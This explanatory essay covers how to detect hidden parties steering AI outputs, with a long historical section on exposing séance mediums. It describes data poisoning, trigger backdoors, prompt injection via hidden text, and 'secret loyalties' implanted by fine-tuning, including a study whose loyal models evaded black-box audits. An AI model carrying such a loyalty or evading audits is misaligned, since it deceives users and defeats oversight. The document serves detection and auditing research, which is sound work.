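# How to detect a hidden party steering an AI system's outputs

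## What does it mean for someone else to be steering an AI system?

A hidden controller of an AI system is a person or organisation that steers the system's outputs without telling its users, operators or auditors. The principal is the party whose interests those outputs serve. The controller and principal are often the same, but a contractor might also tamper with a system for a government that pays it. In information security, the subject falls under integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise what an AI system does. Detection is hard because a steered answer appears in the same window and reads as fluently as any other answer. Investigators who do notice steering still have to work out who is behind it.

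### How a language model produces an answer, and where a controller could act

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer uses to continue a text. The computer calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Developers obtain the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the whole process into six stages, from collecting data to updating the system after release. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides it into eight and lists weaknesses at every stage. For example, suppose that an invented kettle maker, Alder, wants a popular assistant to recommend its kettles.

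Developers begin by gathering text, much of it from the public internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to interfere at this stage through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. Alder could post fake reviews of its kettles and wait for the developer's software to collect them. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot be sure that the text will pass the filters or have the intended effect. However, the number of documents an attacker needs can be small.

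The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn the base model into an assistant. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or pick the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like these. Businesses that license or download a model often fine-tune it again for their own purposes. Covert fine-tuning is the same procedure without disclosure. For example, an engineer secretly paid by Alder might add conversations in which the assistant persuades shoppers to buy an Alder. Most fine-tuning data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker usually needs inside access. They mention one exception, the thumbs-up ratings from users that some developers feed back into training. They also suspect that companies check fine-tuning data less strictly than text from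 the web, because companies expect outsiders to tamper with the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

Poisoning and covert fine-tuning can both leave a backdoor in the model, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger. In the kettle case, the assistant might recommend Alder whenever the user's message contains the word "marmalade" and give balanced advice otherwise. A tester who never types "marmalade" would see only the balanced advice.

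The public uses AI models through systems built around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When a user sends a message, the software assembles one long text. It begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the user usually does not see. The conversation follows, along with any material the software has retrieved to help with the answer, such as web pages or emails. The model continues this text, and the software displays the continuation as the reply.

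An operator can therefore favour Alder with a single line in the system prompt. Outsiders can steer the model too, because it receives the operator's instructions and data such as web pages as text through the same channel. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), this flaw underlies many of the security problems of such systems. In prompt injection, someone exploits it by hiding instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a kettle review might include a line in white letters on a white background asking any AI system to rank Alder first.

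The last step is serving, in which the provider's computers run the model and send back its output. The user has to trust the name on the screen. A provider could advertise a well-known neutral model but run a different one, such as a copy that Alder has fine-tuned. It could also use no model at all and have an Alder salesman type the answers about kettles. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat insiders and operators as a separate class of attacker because they can reach the prompts, logs, model versions and deployment settings. Every update is another chance to interfere, since the system that an auditor examined in March may have different weights or a different system prompt in April.

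### From a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty

With the marmalade backdoor, the controller decides in advance both when the model misbehaves and what it does. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a looser kind of control. It defines a model as having a secret loyalty when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific principal and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Someone must also have intentionally put the disposition there, a requirement made explicit in Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

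Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty shows. At the narrow end the attacker defines a trigger; at the broad end the model assesses every context for an opening. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one action that the attacker specified beforehand to whatever the model selects as useful to the principal in the situation. The four corners look like this for Alder:

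| | Action fixed in advance | Action selected to fit the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | On "marmalade", the assistant names the Alder kettle. | On "marmalade", the assistant does whatever would help Alder in the task at hand. |
| **Broad activation** | Whenever kitchens come up, the assistant names the Alder kettle. | In any task that offers an opening, the assistant helps Alder: a softened product test here, a tilted supplier contract there. |

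The top left corner is the ordinary backdoor and the bottom right is the full secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies a case in between, which it calls a narrow secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model family, to encourage users towards extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the conversation showed that the user already held extreme views that would benefit him. This required no password. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the conditions, in at most 1 in 40 where the user showed no such views, and in at most 1 in 100 where the views favoured some other politician. The flexible trigger made the behaviour less reliable and much slower to instil than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which reached nearly 100% after fewer than 1,000 training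 examples.

It is less clear how far towards the bottom right corner anyone can go. Banerjee and Aarne think the same methods of attack apply along the whole scale and that the difference lies mostly in how capable the model is. In 2026 they judged that existing models could not yet scheme for a principal across many situations, but might soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more confident about the training, which it considers feasible already or nearly so, and less sure that a model could keep such a loyalty concealed. Forethought lists building test models across the whole two-dimensional space as future work, so existing detection results come mainly from the narrower and easier part of it.

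A broad loyalty has a beneficiary, which Kwon and colleagues think gives defenders a starting point even though there is no secret word to find. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, plus another 500 to 2,000 if one counts every insider with access to training at the leading companies. An auditor could work through a list of that length, but not through every possible trigger phrase.

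### Rival explanations for the same answer

Suppose now that an auditor asks the assistant forty times for a good kettle, and it names Alder thirty-one times. A hidden controller would explain this. So would several other things:

- **A disclosed policy.** The operator has a sponsorship deal with Alder and says so in its terms. Someone is steering the answers, but not in secret. Kwon and colleagues call a loyalty of this kind overt, and give the example of a directive in a model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. They think public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with those.
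- **Bias from ordinary data.** Alder sells a lot of kettles, its customers like writing reviews, and the model picked up their enthusiasm in pretraining.
- **Error.** The model confuses Alder with another firm, or relies on a product test from ten years ago. Repeating the question does not rule this out, because a model can make the same mistake every time.
- **An aim that nobody planted.** Training sometimes produces dispositions that no one intended, and favouring a particular party could be one of them.

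The answer is word for word the same in all these cases. Counting more answers can make us more certain that the assistant leans toward Alder, but it doesn't show where the lean came from. Even measuring the lean requires a baseline, and a neutral assistant might name Alder in proportion to its sales, in proportion to its test scores, or as often as every other brand. This ambiguity is a nuisance for kettles but a much bigger problem in politics, where Banerjee and Aarne concede that people with incompatible views of balance will not agree on what "neutral" means.

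An aim that nobody planted is the least familiar of these rival explanations and perhaps the most awkward. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI systems, separates the origin of a motive (inserted or accidental) from its content (loyalty to someone, or anything else). Most discussions conflate the two, but all four combinations are possible. A model could become loyal to its maker by accident, for example because pleasing the company's chief executive happened to coincide with reward during training, or because loyalty to one's creator is so common among the people and fictional characters in its training text. The essay suggests that something like this may explain the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be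 easier to pass off as accidental.

An auditor can remove some of the ambiguity by using a matched control, a case that differs only in the respect under suspicion. Here, the auditor swaps Alder for an equally popular brand with equally good reviews and looks for a difference. Lamerton and Roger made this kind of comparison with politicians. They trained an extra model without the counter-examples that taught the others to refuse when the politician wasn't the intended principal. That model supported other politicians in 19% of the tests, chiefly ones who resembled the principal politically. An auditor who had tried only the principal's name would have mistaken a general leaning for loyalty to one person. Even with a matched control, the auditor needs evidence from outside the answers to show that someone planted the preference.

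### Steering, route and culprit

An audit can produce three different findings, which reports of manipulation often blur. The first is that outputs are steered, meaning that they favour a party because of something someone deliberately and secretly did. The second is the route, such as poisoned data or a line in the system prompt. The third is who is responsible. Each needs its own evidence, and an auditor may reach any of them without the others. If the white-on-white text turns up in a kettle review, the route is clear at once, but the author could be a dealer with a warehouse full of Alder kettles, a competitor hoping to get Alder into trouble, or Alder itself. Knowing who benefits therefore gives the auditor a suspect, but doesn't establish who is responsible.

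The route does narrow down who could be responsible. Almost anyone can put text on the public web, but private fine-tuning data points to someone with inside access, and a changed system prompt points to the operator or to an intruder in the operator's systems. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that deliberate interference also has to enter the development process somewhere and may leave traces in logs, stored data or the record of code changes, which a loyalty that arose by accident would not. The essay gives little weight to a bare preference for some employee of the developer, since models have many odd quirks, and even less if the person is prominent in the training data. A preference that seems designed to escape notice would be much more incriminating.

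According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a company that traces a secret loyalty to the researcher who planted it can lock that person out and retrain the model with far more confidence. Identifying the culprit helps less when it is a state, because states are hard to expel from a network and even harder to prosecute.

### What an auditor gets to see

Which of these findings an auditor can make depends on their access. A black-box auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box auditor can also inspect the weights and the activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. "Grey-box" access lies between the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation, logs and the ability to fine-tune the model for testing. An auditor may be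 able to find a strange preference from the weights alone, but evidence of who put it there is more likely to be in the logs.

The developer's own staff may have all of this. Outside researchers often have only black-box access, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes, and competition has made companies more secretive about their data and model designs. Models with openly published weights, such as those from DeepSeek or the Qwen family, are the main exception, since anyone with enough computing power can download and examine them. For closed models, the developer decides what access third parties get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from black-box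 queries with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information.

Leaving the work to the developer's staff does not solve this problem, because some of the suspects are on that staff. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that would examine it.

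## How did investigators expose the hidden hand at séances?

A séance is a gathering at which people try to communicate with the dead, usually through a medium, someone who claims a special gift for it. Séances spread from the United States to Europe around 1850. Over the next eighty years, mediums produced raps, written messages, floating tables and occasionally a full figure presented as a spirit. Believers and sceptics often agreed that a table had moved but disagreed about who or what had moved it. It could have been the medium acting on purpose, the other people at the table pushing it without noticing, an accomplice who had crept in, or a spirit.

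Investigators usually had to work under conditions set by the medium they suspected, much like an auditor who depends on the company under audit. The medium decided how dark the room should be, who sat where, and which of her limbs a neighbour could hold. She could also announce that nothing would happen that night. Over the decades, investigators took over more of these decisions.

### Faraday's lever

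Table-turning reached Britain in the spring of 1853. A few people sat round a table, rested their hands on it and waited, sometimes for a long time, for it to turn or tilt. They attributed the movement to electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. The physicist Michael Faraday suspected that the sitters were pushing the table without realising it. In *Faraday to the Editor of the Times 28 June 1853*, he described how he tested whether their hands moved the table or followed it.

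He first checked that his equipment would not stop the table from turning. He tied together sandpaper, glass, clay, tinfoil, cardboard, rubber and several other materials, and put the bundle under a sitter's hands. The table turned as usual, so he could rule out these materials as the cause if it later failed to turn.

Next, Faraday stacked smooth cards under the sitters' hands, joined by pellets of soft cement that gave way under a steady sideways push. If the table had moved first, it would have dragged the bottom card ahead of the ones above. Instead, the top card had moved furthest, so the hands had moved before the table.

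He could read the cards only afterwards, so he also built an indicator that worked during the sitting. A light lever pivoted on a point fixed to the table, with its short arm attached to a card under the sitter's hands and its long arm acting as a pointer. If the table moved left before the hands did, the pointer would swing left, but if the hands moved left first, they would pull the short arm with them and the pointer would swing right.

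When the sitters could not see the pointer, it wavered, showing that they were pushing in the direction they wanted the table to go, although they believed they were pressing straight down. When they could see it, the pointer stayed steady and the table stopped turning, even for people who kept trying until they were worn out. Faraday considered this correction of the sitters the most valuable effect of the device. The hidden pointer is stronger evidence, though, because a believer could say that scrutiny had driven the force away when the pointer was in view. With the pointer hidden, the force was still present and could be traced to the sitters' hands.

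Faraday expected the objection that the card might move first and drag the hands along. He answered that an experimenter could replace the card with a scrap of paper weighing a few grains or, in principle, with the skin of the fingertips. If the objection were right, a person holding out bare fingers in the air ought to be pulled around the room. Home News' *The Philosophy of Table-Turning* (1853) reported other objections from a letter to *The Times*. According to the letter, some people had touched the table too lightly to move it by muscular force, and moving tables kept going when the sitters only tapped them. The article added that some of the tables were very heavy. The lever does not fully answer these objections, because it showed the direction and order of the movements but not how hard anyone pushed. But Faraday had noted that fingers go stiff and numb after long pressing, so the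 sitters were poor judges of how lightly they were touching the table.

His method suited honest people with their hands on the table. It would not have caught someone lifting the table with a knee.

### Hodgson and Davey's sham sittings

By the 1880s slate-writing had become one of the most persuasive séance effects, partly because it worked in good light. The medium and the sitter together held a school slate, or two slates with a crumb of pencil between them, often against the underside of a table. They heard scratching, then found a message on the slate. In 1886 Eleanor Sidgwick, of the Society for Psychical Research, concluded that William Eglinton, London's best-known slate-writing medium, was a conjurer. His supporters could counter with a large collection of detailed and sincere testimony.

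Charles Massey argued for trusting witnesses' accounts in a paper that the Society for Psychical Research lists among the defences of séance phenomena. He accepted that witnesses miss things, but denied that an honest witness could make a definite statement flatly inconsistent with what had happened, such as saying that both slates were clean when he took hold of them when they were not. The spiritualist weekly *Light* added a challenge that faulty observation would be worth discussing only once a conjurer could get similar reports from inexperienced witnesses.

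Richard Hodgson, an investigator for the Society, and S. J. Davey, an amateur conjurer, took up the challenge. Davey had once been a believer. He sat with Eglinton in 1884 and was impressed, and soon afterwards he found the word "Beware" on one of his own slates. It turned out to be a joke by his friends. He then learned the tricks and began giving free sittings, often under the name David Clifford.

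Davey did not tell most of his sitters that the writing was conjuring until they had handed in their reports. He didn't claim that spirits helped him either. He urged the sitters to take precautions and asked them to write down what they had seen as soon as possible. Hodgson attended some of the sittings as an ordinary guest, watched Davey's hands at the critical moments and made his own notes. When the two men published the results in 1887, they printed nearly all the reports and accounted for the six they left out.

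Witnesses reported that writing appeared inside locked slates they had guarded. The slates carried quotations from books sitters had picked at random and, in one case, a letter in Japanese. Nobody saw Davey write anything. He remarked that he would happily challenge any medium to repeat these feats under the conditions his witnesses described, because those conditions had not existed.

Hodgson worked out how honest people had come to describe them. Suppose that a witness says he examined a slate and found it clean immediately before the writing appeared. There are four ways for him to be wrong:

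- He never examined it, and his memory has supplied the examination.
- He examined it less thoroughly than he remembers, perhaps on one side only.
- He examined it properly, but at an earlier point in the evening.
- He examined it at the right moment and has forgotten that Davey then took it back for a few seconds.

The third and fourth mistakes are small, but either is enough to hide the trick. Mr Rait, one of the sitters, wrote "immediately" for an interval of about four minutes, and left one of his slates unguarded for about a minute. Mr Legge reported that he had chosen and placed a slate himself, when Davey had done both. Austin Podmore believed that he had watched two slates closely throughout, but his brother, who knew the method in advance, told him that his attention had been elsewhere for two or three minutes. Not every mistake helped the conjurer. One young woman forgot that she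 had taken the precaution of carrying the slate with her to the bookcase.

One family's reports allowed a rough comparison. The father knew all along that the performance was conjuring, the daughter learned this just before she wrote her report, and the mother learned it only after writing hers. All three described the same feat, in which coloured chalks moved and traced a figure on a slate. Hodgson judged that the father's account understated the feat and the mother's exaggerated it. Three people are a small sample, but their beliefs do seem to have affected what they remembered.

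Davey also gave a sitting in the dark, with floating heads. Two women reported that his neighbours had held his hands the whole time. Mr Rait, who was holding the right one, mentioned that he had let go once so that Davey could light the gas and wind up a musical box. Anyone who read only the women's reports would have ruled Davey out.

General cleverness was not enough to work out how the tricks were done. A professional conjurer who exposed fake mediums on stage signed a statement that he could see no explanation by trickery. Another conjurer, Harry Kellar, had said much the same of Eglinton in 1882, apparently before he had studied slate-writing. Kellar later offered to duplicate any medium's performance after seeing it three times. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick knew that Davey was using tricks, but his theory of how Davey had written inside a locked slate was wrong.

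Davey's account also helps explain why mediums were so hard to catch. When a sitter looked too sharp, the performer could produce nothing. A medium who failed only in front of sharp observers would soon attract suspicion, so Davey noted that he would have to arrange some failures for gullible sitters too. He found that an occasional evening with no results made the successes look more mysterious. An investigator therefore needs a record of every sitting and its conditions, including those where nothing happened.

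Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and was a committed spiritualist, thought that Davey must have been a medium as well as a conjurer. In *The Late Mr. S. J. Davey's Experiments* (1893), he accepted that Davey used conjuring, but thought the important question was whether Davey's methods could explain most or all of the slate-writing by professional mediums. Hodgson answered in his *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace* (1893) that this missed the point. The experiments were meant to test how reliable testimony was. If competent witnesses will describe a known trick as impossible, similar descriptions cannot prove that another performance was genuine.

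Wallace was right that this leaves Eglinton's guilt open. Someone still had to connect a particular person with a particular message. One attempt appeared in the same volume as Davey's results. According to the Society for Psychical Research, it compared a letter with some of the supposed spirit writing and attributed both to the same writer.

### Eusapia Palladino and the men on the floor

Eusapia Palladino was the most closely studied medium of her time. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Eusapia Palladino* records that she was born in 1854 to a farming family in southern Italy. Scientists across Europe sat with her and reported that tables rose, curtains billowed and unseen fingers touched them. To control her movements, a sitter on each side usually held her hand and kept a foot against hers, while others tried to watch her knees in generally poor light.

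Her best-known trick worked because her neighbours could feel a hand without being sure which one it was. She twitched and shifted until her hands were close together, then let both neighbours rest their hands on the same one. Each was convinced that he was controlling the hand on his side, which left her other hand free. The trick also worked with feet.

Hodgson took part in sittings with the medium Eusapia Palladino at Cambridge in 1895. The investigators found only weak phenomena and concluded that she cheated, according to the Society for Psychical Research's *Everard Feilding*. Hodgson had deliberately held her loosely to see what she would do. Her supporters complained, with some justification, that he had practically invited her to cheat, but she still chose to do it.

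In 1908 the Society tried again in Naples with three investigators who knew a good deal about fraud. Everard Feilding was a barrister, and Hereward Carrington and William Baggally were both skilled conjurers. They held eleven sittings in a fifth-floor hotel room, which they prepared themselves and searched each time. At her request they hung two thin black curtains across a corner. Behind these they put a small table with toys they had bought in the city, including a tambourine, a trumpet and a toy piano.

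They also hired a shorthand writer. They called out each event as it happened, along with who was holding which hand or foot, and he wrote it down with the time. This removed much of the problem Hodgson had found in Davey's witnesses, because nobody had to reconstruct the evening from memory. The three men recorded movements of furniture, levitations, cold breezes and materialisations, and decided that at least some were certainly genuine.

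A shorthand record preserves what the controllers believed at the time, and they could have been wrong. If Baggally called out that he had the medium's left hand, the clerk wrote that down whether or not it was true. Frank Podmore, a sceptical member of the Society, questioned the report in 1910. Feilding went back to Naples that year with another conjurer, William Marriott, and held five more sittings, which produced nothing that needed a paranormal explanation. In 1992 the psychologist Richard Wiseman suggested that an accomplice could have entered the original sittings through a door behind the curtains. Mary Rose Barrington replied in a paper about "the invisible man who never was".

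By then Palladino had been to New York on a tour Carrington had arranged. The guests at a sitting in December 1909 included the Harvard psychologist Hugo Münsterberg. A man crawled across the floor in the dark and grabbed Palladino's foot near the curtain, and she screamed. She had slipped the foot out of its shoe without being noticed by the neighbour responsible for monitoring it.

In April 1910 investigators observed the medium Eusapia Palladino more carefully, at the home of a Columbia University professor. Conjurers sat on either side of her and pretended to be easily fooled. Two more men, dressed in black, slid under the chairs and lay with their faces close to the table. From there they saw her use one foot in place of two, freeing the other to produce raps and lift the table. At an agreed signal, the conjurers tightened their hold on her, and the phenomena stopped.

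The men on the floor saw something no sitter at the table could see, and Palladino had no reason to perform differently for them because she did not know they were there. However, their evidence covers only those evenings. Carrington (1913) printed an official record of the American sittings in *Personal experiences in spiritualism* and went on defending her. He had never denied that she cheated when people let her.

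### Margery, Houdini and the ruler

In the 1920s the magazine *Scientific American* offered $2,500 to any medium who could produce a physical phenomenon under test conditions. The leading candidate was Mina Crandon, the wife of a Boston surgeon, whom the magazine called "Margery" to protect her privacy. The spirit at her séances was supposedly her dead brother Walter, who whistled, swore, moved objects and rang an electric bell in a wooden box. The bell rang when something pressed down the box's lid.

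The committee consisted of the psychologist William McDougall, the physicist Daniel Comstock, the psychical researchers Walter Franklin Prince and Carrington, and the escape artist Harry Houdini. Houdini first sat with her in July 1924. He had worn a tight rubber bandage below his knee all day to make the skin tender, then rolled up his trouser leg and sat with his bare calf against her ankle. In the dark he felt her leg slide gradually past his towards the bell box, and soon afterwards the bell rang.

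For the next sittings, in August, Houdini brought a heavy wooden box with openings for her neck and arms. At the first sitting, the lid burst open. Houdini said she had forced it with her shoulders, and her side said Walter had done it. Someone had also wedged a piece of rubber into the bell box, which made the bell harder to ring, and Walter's voice accused Houdini. The next night, Walter said Houdini had hidden a ruler in the wooden box to frame his sister. The investigators opened it and found a folding carpenter's ruler.

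Houdini said she had smuggled the ruler in so she could push it out through the neck hole and press the bell. The Crandons said Houdini or his assistant, Jim Collins, had planted it. Collins swore he had not. Decades later, a biography of Houdini printed a story in which Collins admitted throwing the ruler in on Houdini's orders. The story reached the biographer through a magician who disliked Houdini, so it is weak evidence. Nobody has settled who put the ruler there.

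Houdini's box was a good restraint, but he had staked his reputation on the result and had access to the box beforehand. The discovery would have been far more informative if a neutral party had searched the box, the medium and Houdini just before the lid closed. The committee denied the medium the prize in 1925, with Carrington dissenting.

Fingerprints gave better evidence of authorship. From 1926 "Walter" left thumbprints in dental wax, which Margery's supporters considered splendid proof of survival after death. In 1932 E. E. Dudley, a researcher who had been collecting prints from people connected with the sittings, found that the thumbprints matched those of Margery's dentist, who was alive and had supplied the wax. Her defenders disputed the match, but anyone could now compare the prints.

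### An electrical circuit for Rudi Schneider

Rudi Schneider, a young Austrian, specialised in moving objects at a distance. The ghost hunter Harry Price brought him to London in 1929 and replaced some of the hand-holding with electricity. Schneider and the sitters wore gloves and footwear containing metal. When a hand or foot stayed in contact with its neighbour, it completed a circuit and lit a lamp. If the contact broke, the lamp went out in view of everyone.

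Objects moved while the lamps stayed lit. Price announced that Schneider was genuine and offered £1,000 to any conjurer who could produce the same effects under the same conditions. His lamps removed one weakness of the Palladino sittings, since nobody had to concentrate on a pair of hands for two hours. But a lit lamp showed only that metal was touching metal, so it could not rule out an accomplice from outside the circle or a hand that had slipped out of a glove and left the glove in contact.

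Eugène Osty, a French physician, tested Schneider in Paris and guarded the object that Schneider was supposed to move rather than Schneider himself. He passed an invisible infrared beam across the object. Something repeatedly weakened the beam, and photographs taken automatically at those moments showed no arm in it. Osty concluded that Schneider could project an invisible substance.

Price tested Schneider again in 1932. A photograph from that April appears to show Schneider with an arm free behind his back. Price was supposed to be holding both of Schneider's hands at the time, so if the picture is authentic, it also shows that Price had lost his grip on one of them. Price did not publish it until the following year, after Schneider had worked with rival researchers.

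The historian Anita Gregory argued in 1977 that Price had faked the photograph out of spite. Others accept that it exposed the medium. A camera is more reliable than a sitter's memory, but Price had a grievance and controlled the plate and prints, so the dispute is largely about him. He would have avoided much of it if someone else had developed the plate that night and kept the negative.

### Who was typing?

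The same question came up again around 1990 with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a person with a severe disability while that person types. The method came from Australia and spread quickly in the United States. People who had never spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences, and some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, so it mattered a great deal whether the words came from the typist or the helper.

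Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published one of the clearest tests in 1993. They worked at a centre in New York State with 12 people whom its staff regarded as their best facilitated typists, and with nine helpers. The task was to type the name of a familiar object in a picture, and there were three conditions:

| Condition | What the helper did | What the helper saw |
|---|---|---|
| Helper blind | Supported the typist's hand | Nothing |
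| No assistance | Did not touch the typist | Not relevant |
| Two pictures | Supported the typist's hand | A picture that was sometimes the same as the typist's and sometimes different |

In the third condition, the typist and the helper could each see only their own picture, so neither knew whether the two matched. The typed word showed who had written it only when the pictures differed, for example when the typist saw a shoe and the helper a cup. If both saw a cup, either of them could have written "cup".

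The typists could not name the pictures without the helpers' assistance. When the typist and helper saw different pictures, the only answers that matched either one named the helper's. Like Faraday's table-turners, the helpers had been steering without knowing it, and they sincerely felt that someone else was moving the keys.

Later studies mostly agreed. An abstract on the Behaviorist Book Club's site describes a study of ten people with autism, aged 14 to 51. Each participant had two sessions with no help, two with partial help and two with full help, and the helper knew the material in half of the trials. Every correct answer depended on the helper's knowledge.

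Simon and colleagues (1994) asked seven students about an activity they had just finished, and controlled whether the helper knew what it was. All four helpers guided the typing to a large degree. One student did pass on correct information in two trials, which is a reason to test each person separately. But two successes are much less than the fluent essays that had made the method famous.

Supporters of facilitated communication replied that formal tests make people anxious, that naming pictures is hard for some people with autism, and that a hostile experimenter destroys the trust the method depends on. These problems could reasonably explain a blank page or a wrong word, but they don't explain why a typist would correctly name a picture that only the helper could see.

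### The defenders' two main replies

Spiritualists had been making the same complaint for a century, that mediums needed darkness, harmony and sympathetic company, and that strict controls suppressed the phenomenon. Massey thought a sitter could cooperate mentally with the medium and still watch with scientific care. Hodgson, who had tried to do both, doubted that anyone had enough attention.

The complaint has some merit. If strict control would stop both a real but delicate power and a trick, a sitting where nothing happens does little to distinguish them. Feilding's five disappointing evenings in 1910 are therefore weak evidence, and so is the moment when Palladino's effects stopped because the conjurers had tightened their grip.

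The most convincing tests let the effect happen and recorded where it came from, so defenders could not claim that the test had suppressed it. Faraday's hidden pointer moved while the sitters were still pushing. Palladino's table kept moving while two men watched her foot, and Wheeler's typists kept typing.

The other main reply was that catching one trick does not prove that everything was trickery. Palladino's supporters relied on this heavily, because they could hardly deny the tricks. Morselli addressed the comparison with conjurers in *Mediumship and Conjuring (in Connection with Eusapia Palladino)*. He was a professor of psychiatry at Genoa and a bitter sceptic until thirty sittings with her convinced him that the effects were real. He attributed them to unknown forces of the human body and did not believe in "John King", the spirit guide she credited.

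The reply is logically correct, since a person who cheats on Monday may still do something remarkable on Tuesday. But the exposure should lower trust in Tuesday's evidence, particularly if it depends on a control that she defeated on Monday. The Naples report relied heavily on people beside her who believed they had hold of her hands and feet, and the sittings in Cambridge and New York showed how badly such people could be mistaken. The Psi Encyclopedia records that the Naples investigators thought tighter control reduced the cheating without eliminating the phenomena. Critics thought the phenomena disappeared once the restraint was adequate. Settling the dispute would have required an event that a free hand or foot could not explain, produced under a control she had never beaten and repeated for people who were not already convinced.

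### The controls

Six controls came out of these investigations, and several of them carry over to AI systems, though not always neatly:

- The investigator sets the conditions. Feilding's team chose and searched the room, although they still hung the curtains that Palladino asked for.
- An instrument replaces the witness wherever it can, as Faraday's lever and Price's lamps did. A neutral person should keep the instrument and its records.
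- Known shams measure the witnesses. Without Davey's fake sittings, nobody could have said how much an honest report was worth.
- Someone skilled in deception takes part, preferably in the particular kind of deception under suspicion. Kellar was a fine conjurer and Eglinton still fooled him.
- Some of the observation is unannounced, so that the suspect cannot save the trick for a safer evening.
- The investigator withholds information from the suspected author and then checks whether the answer contains it. Wheeler's team needed only two different pictures.

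## Can questioning the model reveal a hidden controller?

The easiest way to look for a hidden controller is to ask the model whether it has one. The auditor needs only the chat window that every customer has, and an answer that named the controller would save months of work. A denial is much less informative, because even a sincere one can be false. The sitters in Faraday's table-turning experiments sincerely denied pushing the table, although they were pushing it. Auditors have therefore tried to bring out a hidden loyalty in ways that do not depend on the model reporting it accurately.

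### Ways of asking

In direct questioning, the auditor asks whom the model secretly serves, when the loyalty shows and what the model does about it.

With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "I am secretly loyal to", and the model continues from there, so it can't open with a refusal. In one variant, the prefilled text looks like private notes the model makes before it replies.

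The auditor can also remove the chat format, including the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. The model then continues the text much as it did in pretraining. If it was trained to be discreet only when acting as the assistant, it may complete a sentence about the assistant's loyalties even though it would refuse to discuss them in a chat.

Another method is to have the model write the user's messages as well as its own. A model trained on conversations with a particular kind of user may then invent that kind of user. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a test model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and treated everyone else normally. An automated investigator with an ordinary chat window rarely discovered the favouritism. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages,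 the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Petri and other automated auditors

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other models to question a target model, so it can hold more conversations than a person could. A researcher describes in a few sentences what to look for. An auditor model then plans a scenario, writes a system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Finally, a judge model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, and people read the worst ones. In the first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models, and cautioned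 that this was too few to explore many unusual cases.

Invented scenarios often look artificial, and a model may behave differently if the text reveals that the scenario is a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how well Petri's transcripts passed for real use. In audits of coding work, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%, a large improvement that still left plenty of clues.

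Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and some measures against this problem. Version 3.0 has an add-on that runs the target with its real system prompt and its usual surrounding software. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls the tool.

### How much the auditor has to know already

Lamerton and Roger tried all these methods on their Qwen-2.5 test models, the ones that encouraged extreme acts on behalf of one politician when the user already held suitably extreme views. They tested the three sizes, plus the extra model trained without counter-examples. They also varied how much the auditor knew at the start, from almost nothing to practically everything:

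| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate with fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activated this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both | 0–33% |

The rates in the table cover four trained models and five fixed-prompt techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefill, text without the chat format, and conversations in which the model wrote both sides. For each technique, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts per level and sampled three answers to each prompt from each model, giving 30 completions per combination of model, level and technique.

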